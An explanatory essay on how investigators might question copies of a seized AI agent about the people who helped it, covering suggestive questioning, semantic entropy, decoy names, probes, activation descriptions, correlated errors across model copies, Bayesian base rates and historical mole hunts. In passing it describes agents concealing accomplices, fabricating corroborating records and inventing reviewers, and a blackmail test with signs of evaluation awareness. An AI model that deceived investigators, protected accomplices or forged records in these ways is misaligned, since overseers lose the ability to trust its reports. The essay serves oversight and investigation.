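Long interviews are still risky for a model because the questioner's claims pile up in its context. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues, who repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times to older chatbots. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed three of the statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth. Restarting the model from a saved copy, unlike giving it a break, removes everything the questioner has said.

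False evidence probably works on models at least as well as on people. An innocent person usually remembers where he was, but a copy with no record of the reset has nothing that contradicts a false claim about it. Even eyewitnesses are open to suggestion. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that misleading AI summaries of a video cut viewers' accuracy about it from 84% to 45%.

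It is less clear whether offers of leniency affect a model as they affect people. People accept deals partly because they fear something worse, and Heaton's bargaining failed. But a model trained to give users what they ask for could treat "we'll go easy on you if you give us names" as a request for names. Investigators don't need to settle this, because they can leave the offer out.

Rapport helps people to talk, but it may not carry over to models either, because friendly or emotional language could just as easily make a model more eager to agree. The information-gathering style has another advantage, whatever the model's feelings, because the copy cannot be repeating Daniel's name from the question if the questioner never mentions him.

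Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, tried versions of these methods on language models to tell whether a model had learned about a person in training. They used real people from Wikipedia and invented people whose names joined halves of two real names. They asked about each person in several ways and checked whether the answers agreed. On one model, varying the clues identified up to 72.5% of the real people while wrongly accepting 1% of the invented ones. Replacing true clues with false ones, in imitation of the Reid technique, identified at most 15% of the real people on that model. On the other models, the best results with false clues were between 23.5% and 41.5%, but on every model at least one way of asking that used only true clues identified more. The models were old, and knowing about a person is different from knowing what he did, so this is only modest support for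 avoiding false clues.

### A procedure for questioning a copy

These findings suggest the following procedure. Steps 5, 6 and 8 apply from the first question onwards.

1. Save an untouched copy of the weights, context and memory store before anyone types a question, and question only duplicates.

2. Ask for open recall. "Describe your work between 1 and 12 March, including any contact with people" is better than "Who helped you?", which assumes that somebody did.

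3. Allow "I don't know". Tell the copy that this is a complete answer, that an act may have had no human helper, and that nobody expects a particular number of names.

4. Ask for the basis of each name. The copy should identify the message or note, give its date and quote the words that matter, and an investigator should then open the original. A persuasive explanation isn't enough. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models at judging a writer's age and found that DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations of its errors. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence.

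5. Withhold the facts of the case. If the questioner mentions that the disk left through the loading bay, the copy can no longer show any knowledge of its own by saying so. Police sometimes reveal a detail to a suspect by accident and later believe that it came from him.

6. Use a questioner who doesn't know the suspects. Someone who suspects Daniel may ask about his team first, or accept "I don't know" more readily about everybody else. A colleague who has read the file can prepare the neutral opening questions but should stay out of the session.

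7. Start each new line of questioning from a fresh copy. In the study that Hedrih describes, most models corrected their own false answers when they saw them again in a new conversation. This isn't guaranteed, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet made only four errors but corrected none of them. A fresh copy also has the same weights and saved notes as the last one, so it will inherit any mistakes in them.

8. Record every prompt, file and setting, which tracing the names requires anyway. Anthropic's researchers found that different wording got different answers from the same point in a run, so nobody can judge a name properly without seeing the question that came before it.

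### The password reset, questioned badly and well

At the hypothetical company, the first investigator already suspects someone in the network team. He starts by telling the copy he needs a name for every act on his list. The copy replies that somebody reset a password on 4 March but that its records don't show who. He asks whether it is sure, and it apologises and repeats its answer. He then asks whether Daniel's team had access to the password system, and the copy says the team did.

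He then falsely claims to have recovered a message in which Daniel admits to the reset. The copy answers that it hasn't seen one but can't rule it out. When he asks for the fifth time, "So who reset the password?", it says "Daniel Marsh". He drafts a sentence stating that Marsh reset the password to help the agent. The copy objects to "to help", so he changes it to "which helped", and the copy agrees. Only this sentence goes into his report, where it looks as if the agent confessed and identified its accomplice.

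The second investigator hasn't seen the list of suspects. She starts a fresh copy, asks it to describe its work in early March and any contact with people, and tells it that "I don't know" is a complete answer. The copy mentions the reset and says it doesn't know who did it. She asks what it is relying on, and it quotes a log entry that names no one. She asks whether any other record bears on the question. It finds none, so she correctly moves on without a name to report for the reset.

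The copy has also mentioned a reply from Anna Kellner's account about door badges. The investigator asks which message Kellner was answering, and the copy quotes the one signed with a manager's name. The investigator then asks what the records show about Kellner's understanding of the request, and the copy can't find anything. An earlier copy said that Kellner "knew what she was doing", but this interview gives no reason to believe it.

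### When neutral questions miss a real helper

Open questions can fail to identify a real helper. A copy that is hiding one can answer "I don't know", and an honest copy may overlook a single message in a very long context unless somebody points it to the right day. If the helper still has access to the company's systems, missing that person could be worse than spending a week checking innocent people.

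In experiments with people, the odds of a true confession were about 2.4 times as high in information-gathering interviews as when interviewers simply asked whether the person did it. But those subjects were confessing to their own acts. Nobody has shown that the same approach gets an AI system to reveal other people, and a system that is concealing a helper might name them only in response to a more pointed question.

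Once investigators have saved the model's open account, they can ask pointed questions. They should use a fresh copy of the model and record exactly what each question revealed. If they ask whether Daniel reset the password and the copy answers yes, the name should carry almost no weight as evidence, since they supplied it. They can then use decoy names and repeated runs to test how readily the copy agrees to any name. They don't need to lie about the evidence, because a true date or a real message gives the copy something to search for.

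A pointed question is most useful when it leads to a record nobody had noticed. Three people share the night-shift account that sent "disk is out", and investigators might ask a fresh copy of the model which of them wrote it. If it answers "Victor Osei" without giving a reason, they have learned very little. But if it finds an earlier message from the account saying the sender will be on leave the following week, they can check the staff rota to see which of the three was away.

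## Testing the names and estimating how many are right

The second investigator got one answer from one copy, and another fresh copy might answer the same question differently because the software picks each token partly at random. Investigators can ask many copies, change the wording and mix in names they know to be wrong to learn how readily the system produces a name without good grounds. These tests can't show that a named person helped, but if investigators also try the system on cases where they know the answer, they can roughly estimate how many of the twelve names are right.

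### Asking fresh copies the same question

The simplest test is to ask ten fresh copies of the AI the same question, such as who sent the message "disk is out", and compare the answers. "Victor Osei", "It was Victor, from the night shift" and "Osei sent it" all mean the same thing, but a program that compared only the words would count them as different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning.

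They first sample several answers from the model, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. A language model then sorts the answers into groups, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is

*SE* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of the answers in group *c* and the sum covers all the groups. This is the simpler of two versions. The other weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its words, and the two performed about equally well.

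If all ten copies name Osei, the entropy is 0. If eight name Osei, one names somebody else and one says it can't tell, the entropy is about 0.64. Ten different names give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. Ten copies that all answer "I don't know" also score 0, so an entropy of 0 doesn't always mean that the copies agreed on a name.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of question sets and models, and the models are now old. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is rated more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, against 0.69 for a measure that did not account for meaning.

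A list of twelve names with a sentence about each contains many claims, and two copies may give them in different orders. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to the original model. Investigators can do the same by turning "Victor took the disk out" into "Who, if anyone, took the disk out?" and measuring the entropy of the answers about each act separately.

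### Stable errors

A consistent answer can still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to catch wrong answers that are arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They warn that it does not catch lies or mistakes a model has learned from bad data. A copy that protects a helper by naming the same innocent colleague every time would get a perfect score for consistency.

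Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeated the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so a better model's remaining errors are more likely to be the kind that semantic entropy misses.

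An agent's records can produce stable errors, as with the compaction summary that had Anna Keller's name in place of Anna Kellner's. Every fresh copy that reads the summary will probably name Keller, so the entropy will be 0 even though the name is wrong. High entropy is more informative, because if ten copies give six names for one act, the records probably don't show who did it, and investigators should stop asking the copies and look for other evidence.

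### Changing the wording

Investigators can also ask the same question in several ways. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, checked that the meaning had not changed, and put them to 13 models. They turned off random sampling, so any difference came from the wording. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points, but for up to 23% of the questions, depending on the model and the test, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the paraphrases. Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. Newer models have since replaced all 13, so current systems may be more consistent.

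If the copy names Osei when asked who "took" the disk but nobody when asked who "removed" it, the name depends on the phrasing and deserves little trust. It may still be correct, because Faghih and colleagues found that models often gave the right answer to some wordings of a question but not others. A name that appears once in five attempts may therefore be worth checking against the logs.

The paraphrases must have the same meaning. If only some of them assume a helper, a difference between the answers measures the effect of that assumption. Rewording also won't expose the error in Keller's case, because the copy will rely on the same faulty summary however the question is worded.

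### Asking the copy how sure it is

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80% of the names it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Models differ widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored current models on the gap between the probabilities they stated and the results. Two models did better than the human tester, but newer models did not always do better than older ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident.

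Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested several models on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97% of the answers right and Gemini got 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol but stated an average confidence of only 89%. An investigator who hears "98%" needs to know that model's record on similar questions, and no such record exists for questions about accomplices.

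The copy's stated confidence can still help to rank the names. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and stated its chance for each. It then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. Its stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that for a random pair of one success and one failure, it had usually given the success the higher chance. If the copy is 90% sure of one name and 40% sure of another, it would be reasonable to check the first name first, without believing either number.

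### Decoy names

Investigators mix the names they are testing with decoys, the names of people who can't have helped. They ask a separate fresh copy of the AI about each person, in the same words. Suppose the copies say yes for 80% of the suspects and 40% of the decoys (both figures are invented). A yes is then only twice as common for suspects as for people who are certainly innocent, so "yes, Daniel helped" is very weak evidence.

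Models do behave like this when they lack knowledge. In an example from *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. The proposed correction has the model write rival answers, state its confidence in each, and divide its confidence in the first answer by the total. Rivals count for less if they overlap with each other or don't contradict the first answer, and the correction never raises the original figure.

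For example, suppose the copy is 80% confident that Daniel Marsh reset the password on 4 March. Asked separately about three teammates, it is 70%, 60% and 70% confident that each of them did it. These invented figures add up to 280%, although only one person reset the password. Dividing 80 by 280 gives Marsh about 29%, only slightly above the 25% that each of the four would get if the copy had no idea who did it.

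The same research found that producing an answer and judging one are different tasks for a model. The answer a small model was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be true on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions. A copy can therefore name someone else when asked "Who reset the password?" but say yes when asked "Did Daniel reset the password?", even if nobody has pressured it.

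Decoys are useless if they are too easy to reject, because a copy can dismiss a name that appears nowhere in its files without knowing anything about the crime. A good decoy has the right sort of job and appears in the files about as often as the suspects do, but can be shown to have been elsewhere. Using a real colleague puts an innocent person's name into the interview record, so it is safer to add invented employees to the staff directory in a duplicate and mark them clearly in the investigators' notes. Even good decoys will not expose the error about Keller, because the summary supports her name and none of theirs.

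### Probes

Since investigators have the weights, they can also use a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the model's answer from its internal activity, usually whether the answer is right. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to estimate semantic entropy from the activity behind a single answer, which avoids having to sample ten.

Probes worked better than repeated sampling on the stable errors that Tan and colleagues studied. They scored between 0.75 and 0.86 when trained and tested on the same kind of question. Their scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when they were trained on one set of questions and tested on another. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar decline in a detector of this type. A probe trained on trivia may work poorly on questions about who carried a disk, and nobody has a large collection of accomplice questions with known answers to train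 it on.

Tan and colleagues improved the results by also feeding each answer to a second model and reading the second model's internal activity. The second model had often learned the fact that the first got wrong. The company probably wouldn't get this benefit, because no model learned in training who approved a request on 6 March.

### Descriptions of internal states

A newer tool describes a model's internal activity in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic adapt two copies of a model. The first takes the activity at one point in a text and writes a short description of it. The second rebuilds the activity from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activity match the original closely, and their best versions recover 60% to 80%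 of the original's variation.

Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that a close match between an internal state and its reconstruction doesn't show that the description is right about what the state does. To rebuild the state, the second copy needs a description that picks it out, and a wrong description can do that. In their example, a description links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the mention of those words. If someone replaced the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activity.

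They contrast this with interventions such as steering. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model answers "Austin". Earlier researchers had found a feature that seemed to stand for Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the feature, replacing it would probably not have produced that answer.

In one intervention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", then converted the edit back into internal activity. This changed how the model ended the line about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect a state to the model's behaviour, but think they leave open whether the state is a belief, an instruction or something else. They also point out that the tool is meant for detecting hidden goals and deception,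 and that outside a laboratory nobody has planted a known answer to check it against. That point seems right, and it applies fully to a seized agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means.

A description could be most useful for giving investigators a reason to distrust a name, for example if the copy answers "Victor Osei" while the description mentions guessing a plausible night-shift worker. A description might also mention somebody the copy hasn't named, which could be a first hint that the copy is concealing a helper. But names are the kind of detail these descriptions get wrong. The description of a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, may include a false claim that the text mentions a particular king. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true,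 so investigators should discount a name that appears in only one description.

Investigators can also test the agent without any such tool by copying it, changing "Victor" to another name in the copy's memory note of 11 March, and asking the copy who took the disk out. If the answer changes with the note, the copy was relying on the note. That doesn't show whether the note was true, and neither would a perfect reading of the copy's internal states.

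### Why copies are not independent witnesses

When two strangers separately describe the same robber, their agreement is good evidence because they stood in different places and would have made different mistakes. Ten copies of one agent have the same weights and read the same files, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Asking more copies shows more precisely how this system tends to answer, but gives no further evidence of what happened on 11 March.

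A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of opinions and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which tested repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth about 2.6 independent ones. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not remedy this.

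*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the problem slightly differently, though the practical result is the same. Repeated samples from one model may be nearly independent, like rolls of a loaded die, and voting stops helping because the model keeps returning to the same answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) adds that agreement among samples from a single model can be a good guide to which of its answers are right, even though the panel is less accurate than one of different models. The copies' agreement therefore has some evidential value, provided that investigators have measured how well it predicts correct answers.

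They should at least give each fresh copy its own random seed, to avoid creating further links between the copies. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable connection between one model's errors on different questions when the model drew each answer independently. A connection appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or a set of worked examples.

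Models from different companies look like a better source of second opinions, but they also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to panels of models that judged short texts:

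| Panel | Opinions | Worth in independent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 3.8 |

The three leading models in the table were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Hossain and colleagues also trained two versions of one small model that differed only in the seed, which copies of a seized agent share, and the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

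Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Correctness was defined by the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could have identified that model from the votes.

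Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. When one model gave a stable wrong answer to a question, a second model gave the same stable wrong answer only 9.6% of the time. Their models wrote free answers, which can be wrong in many more ways than answers on a multiple-choice test. For a question about people in an agent's files, the number of possible wrong answers is somewhere in between. Tieman and Markou's results in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) suggest choosing a second model whose writing shares few patterns with the first's. They used a compression program to measure shared patterns in the writing of 38 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar.

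Any second model will have to read the first one's files, so its answer isn't independent evidence of who was involved. It might catch a wrong surname in the summary by finding that Kellner's account sent the approval. If a helper planted a false note, the second model will probably be misled by it too.

### A calibration trial

Investigators can estimate how many of an agent's names are right by testing it on cases where they know the answer. They set up a simulated company and run the same agent there, with the same software, memory store and compaction settings. Staff or other models play the employees. Some knowingly help it, some answer a message that appears to come from their manager, and one uses a colleague's account. The investigators keep a sealed list of who did what.

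When the agent has finished, someone who hasn't seen the list questions a copy in the same way as in the real case. The organisers then count the helpers it named, the helpers it missed and the innocent people it named. They should also record how sure the copy was and where each name came from, to see whether confident names or names with a log entry are right more often. Some runs should have no helpers, because a copy that names people after working alone gives reason to doubt its other lists.

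In an invented example, investigators run 20 simulated deployments with four helpers each, and the copies name 60 of the 80 helpers and 180 innocent people. That is 75% of the helpers and an average of nine innocent people per run. If each helper counted as a separate test, the true share of helpers that copies name could plausibly be between about 65% and 83%. But helpers in the same run share the same agent and records, so the real uncertainty is greater.

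The result may not carry over to the real case for several reasons. First, the agent may recognise the simulation and behave differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. It never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but descriptions of its internal states referred to a constructed scenario. These descriptions can be wrong, though signs of such awareness became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. An agent may also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did.

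A trial is also likely to include too little irrelevant material. Sánchez gave agents questions about a set of financial documents, first with only the documents that contained the answers, then with many irrelevant ones added. Accuracy fell from 85% to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 83% to 79% for GPT-5.6-sol. On the questions that needed the most steps, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71% across the six models when they had all the documents. The copy would probably do better in a simulated company with a few hundred messages than on a year of real correspondence.

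Finally, the real agent may have had a reason to protect someone or to blame someone else, and an actor in a two-week simulation may not give the simulated agent such a reason. Real helpers may also have hidden their identities more carefully than the actors. Investigators can vary all these conditions and see how much the results change. If the share of correct names stays between 20% and 30% across very different simulations, they have some grounds for using it. If it ranges from 5% to 70%, they should report that range instead of the average.

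### Three right names out of twelve

The rest of the calculation uses the invented trial results and the hypothetical company, so its numbers are invented too. Four of the company's 2,000 employees and contractors helped. The copy has a 75% chance of naming each helper, and it also names nine innocent people. On average, it names three helpers, so three of the twelve names are right. If nothing distinguishes one name from another, each has a 25% chance of belonging to a helper.

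Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that investigators can apply to other evidence later. It starts from the base rate, the share of helpers among everyone who might be named, and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the person helped than if the person did not:

odds after the naming = odds before × likelihood ratio

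Four people helped and 1,996 did not, so before the copy names anyone, the odds that a given person helped are 1 to 499. The copy has a 75% chance of naming a given helper and a 9 in 1,996 chance, or about 0.45%, of naming a given innocent person. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 166. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 3, so a named person has about a 25% chance of being a helper.

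Even with a ratio of 166, a named person is probably innocent, because helpers were so rare to begin with. A report that quoted the ratio alone would mislead almost anyone, since a ratio that high sounds like overwhelming evidence.

The ratio also depends on whom investigators compare the person with. Suppose only 60 people appear in the agent's files, and the four helpers and nine wrong names all come from those 60. The agent could never have named the other 1,940, so its failure to name them does not show that it can tell helpers from innocent people.

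| | Everyone at the company | People in the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 60 |
| Helpers | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of being a helper before the naming | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| Chance that the copy names a given helper | 75% | 75% |
| Chance that it names a given innocent person | 9 in 1,996 (0.45%) | 9 in 56 (16%) |
| Likelihood ratio of the naming | 166 | 4.7 |
| Chance that a named person helped | 25% | 25% |

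Both calculations are correct. The larger ratio, 166, combines two pieces of evidence. Appearing in the files multiplies the odds by about 36, and being named multiplies them by 4.7. Investigators who have read the files already know who appears in them. If they start with those 60 people and then apply the larger ratio, they count the files twice and get 92%.

The same mistake can happen when a second copy gives the same twelve names. An investigator who treats the copy as an independent witness multiplies each person's odds of having helped by 166 again, raising them from 1:3 to about 55:1, or a probability of about 98%. That can't be right, because it implies nearly twelve helpers in a company that has four. Even the smaller ratio of 4.7 would wrongly raise the probability to 61%.

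If the second copy would repeat the list whether or not the names were right, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that a name is right stays at 25%. A calibration trial can check this by questioning two copies after every run. Suppose the second copy repeats 95% of the first one's correct names and 90% of its wrong ones. The ratio is about 1.06, and a name that both copies give has a 26% chance of being right.

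The answer depends more on the estimate of how many people helped. If there were two helpers and the copy still named twelve people, an average of one and a half names would be right, and each name would have a 12.5% chance of being right. With eight helpers, that chance would be 50%. Four was only an estimate, so investigators should repeat the calculation for every number of helpers consistent with the records.

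The 25% is also an average over twelve people, and investigators know different things about each. They have traced Daniel Marsh's name to their own question and Anna Keller's to a faulty summary. If those two names are almost certainly wrong and the expected number of correct names is still three, each of the other ten has about a 30% chance of being right.

On average the list also misses one of the four helpers. That person is among the 48 people in the agent's files whom the copy did not name, so each of them still has about a 2% chance of being a helper. That is ten times the chance for a random employee before anyone questioned the copy.

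## Looking for independent evidence about a named person

Each of the twelve people the agent named has about a 25% chance of having helped, and asking more copies of the agent barely changes that figure. To learn much more, investigators need evidence that is independent of the AI, meaning evidence that would exist, and that they would have found, even if the AI had never named the person.

Suppose a bank holds a record of a payment to Victor Osei on 12 March. The record would exist whatever the copy said about him, but investigators might not have found it if the copy hadn't named him. They would have found it anyway if they were already checking everyone who worked that night, but not if they requested only Osei's records, and only because his name was on the list.

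Evidence that exists only because of the AI adds almost nothing to what the AI has already said. But a genuine bank record can still be strong evidence even if investigators found it by following up a name the AI gave, since most investigations start from a lead. The investigators have to work out how often the same search would turn up something similar about an innocent person.

### Outside evidence and its innocent explanations

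Almost any record that could link an employee to the agent also has an innocent explanation:

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from an account the agent controlled | Ordinary freelance work, a refund or an expense claim | An invoice, finished work, or a normal price |
| Badge or login record from the time of the act | The job requires it, or somebody else used the account | The person's pattern on other days; camera footage |
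| Message held by a phone company, mail provider or recipient | The sender thought a manager had asked | What the sender had learned by that date |
| Stolen file on a laptop, or fingerprints on a disk | Somebody else controlled the laptop; a technician handles disks every day | When the file arrived, and where the disk had been |
| Phone location near a handover | The person lives, works or exercises nearby | Whether the phone is often there |
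| Colleague who saw the person carrying equipment | The person was doing their job, or the colleague is mistaken | Whether the colleague reported it before hearing the accusation |

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001, left evidence of several of these kinds. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, he deposited much of the cash he got from the KGB in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The money alone might not have exposed him, because he explained his spending with stories about family wealth, and his mother did give him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s.

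His computer searches would have been harder to explain. He repeatedly searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. An innocent employee might look up his own name out of nerves or vanity, but very few would look up an obscure hiding place used by spies. The FBI could have audited these searches but didn't. The hypothetical company might find similar evidence if an employee had searched the security records for one of the agent's accounts before anyone else knew the account mattered.

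There was also a witness, Hanssen's brother-in-law, who was another FBI agent. In 1990 he heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and he told a supervisor, who dismissed it. Nobody had accused Hanssen at the time, so an accusation can't have shaped the report. By contrast, a colleague who is asked "Have you ever noticed anything odd about Victor?" learns who is under suspicion, and most people can remember something odd about a colleague if they try.

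### Evidence that only looks like corroboration

An agent that can send e-mail, create calendar entries and edit files can produce records that agree with its account. If a memory note names Osei and a shared calendar has the entry "Victor, loading bay", the agent may have written both. It could also have invented a colleague to vouch for the story, as Mythos 5 invented reviewers. Even a bank's record proves only that a transfer took place. The agent may have ordered it, and the recipient may not have known what it was for. As with the agent's logs, investigators should compare each record with a copy the agent could not have changed.

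Accurate details can also mislead when they fit more than one person. Suppose the copy says that Osei carried the disk through the loading bay at 23:10, and camera footage shows someone carrying a disk there at that time. If the person's face isn't visible, the footage fits all three people who share the night-shift account equally well. An investigator can check for this by replacing Osei's name with another person's and seeing whether the evidence still fits. If it does, it corroborates the event but isn't evidence that Osei was the person involved.

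The most tempting mistake is to search one person's life until something suspicious turns up. Several years of almost anyone's bank statements, messages and travel records will contain a cash deposit, a deleted conversation or a trip that nobody can explain. If investigators examine only Osei, they will probably find something similar, and they won't know how unusual it is.

### What a payment adds to a name

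The difference between a planned search and an open-ended one can be large. The following numbers are invented, like those in the calibration trial.

Before they see any bank records, the investigators decide to look for a transfer from an account that the agent controlled, made within two weeks of one of the acts and with no invoice. They estimate that they would find one for 60% of helpers, because some took cash or wanted no money, and for 2% of innocent people. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 2, or 30. A named person starts with odds of 1 to 3, so finding one raises the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

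The table illustrates this with 1,200 people whom copies have named in similar cases. If each has a 25% chance of having helped, 300 of them helped and 900 did not.

| | Payment defined beforehand | Anything suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers with a match | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Innocent people with a match | 18 of 900 (2%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Chance that a person with a match helped | 91% | 40% |

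In the last column, the investigators open the records without first deciding what would count as a match, and they accept a cash deposit, a new loan or an expensive holiday. If they would find such evidence for 30% of innocent people, a match raises the chance that the person is guilty only to 40%, so the person is still more likely to be innocent. A report could describe either result as "financial evidence corroborating the AI's statement".

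The share of innocent people with a match can easily rise from 2% to about 30%. This happens if investigators would accept any of 18 unrelated oddities, each found in 2% of innocent people. Helpers have ordinary oddities too, so the share of helpers with a match would also rise, to about 72%. Allowing for that raises the probability that the named person helped only from 40% to 44%. An open-ended search may still uncover the exact transfer that a careful investigator would have specified in advance, and that transfer would be just as rare. But people who decide what is suspicious after seeing the records find it hard to be honest about what else they would have accepted.

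Even the planned search can mislead if the agent named the person because of the payment. Suppose the agent paid a freelance photographer for an ordinary job, and the copy names her because the payment is in its files. Few employees will have received such a payment, but it may be common among the innocent people whom this agent names. If 30% of those innocent people had received one, the answer would again be 40%. As with the naming, the right comparison is with innocent people who had dealings with the agent, not with the whole company.

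### Peter Karlow and the name that began with K

The CIA once matched a few true clues to the wrong employee. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, said that the KGB had an agent inside the CIA, known as "Sasha", who had worked in Germany by 1953. He recalled seeing Sasha's real name and thought it sounded Polish, began with K and ended in "ski". Royden (2011), in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, recounts that Golitsyn then saw a list of CIA staff and contract employees with Slavic names and immediately pointed to "Klibanski".

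Klibanski was the birth name of Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had served in Germany, so both the name and the country fitted. But Golitsyn had remembered only parts of a name and picked a complete one that matched them. The company's agent made a similar mistake when it combined a note about "Anna" with a staff directory and produced Anna Keller.

The FBI investigated Karlow fully and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha. The CIA pressed him to resign anyway, reportedly at the urging of James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence. Deseret News' *20 year search for CIA moles was shattering* reports that Karlow secretly received compensation in 1989.

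In February 1964, Golitsyn supplied more details about Sasha. These led investigators to Igor Orlov, who had worked for the CIA in Germany under the name Aleksandr Kopatskiy. "Sasha" is a common short form of Aleksandr, and Kopatskiy fits the description of the surname. The correction depended on these new details about Sasha, since nothing that investigators could have learned about Karlow's habits or finances would have led them to Orlov.

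Golitsyn may have been partly wrong even about Orlov, the man who matched the name. The CIA's *Of Moles and Molehunters*, a 1993 review of books about these investigations, accepts Orlov as a likely Soviet source but points out that he never had access to the kind of intelligence Golitsyn attributed to him. It argues that an American military officer in Germany supplied that material, and that Golitsyn had seen reports from both men and confused them.

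Another defector, Yuriy Nosenko, gave a lead that pointed to the same military officer. Angleton's staff thought Nosenko was a Soviet plant, partly because he contradicted Golitsyn, their favourite source, so they never compared the two men's leads. Comparing them would have been the staff's best chance of catching a real spy, and according to the CIA review, it would very likely have identified the officer.

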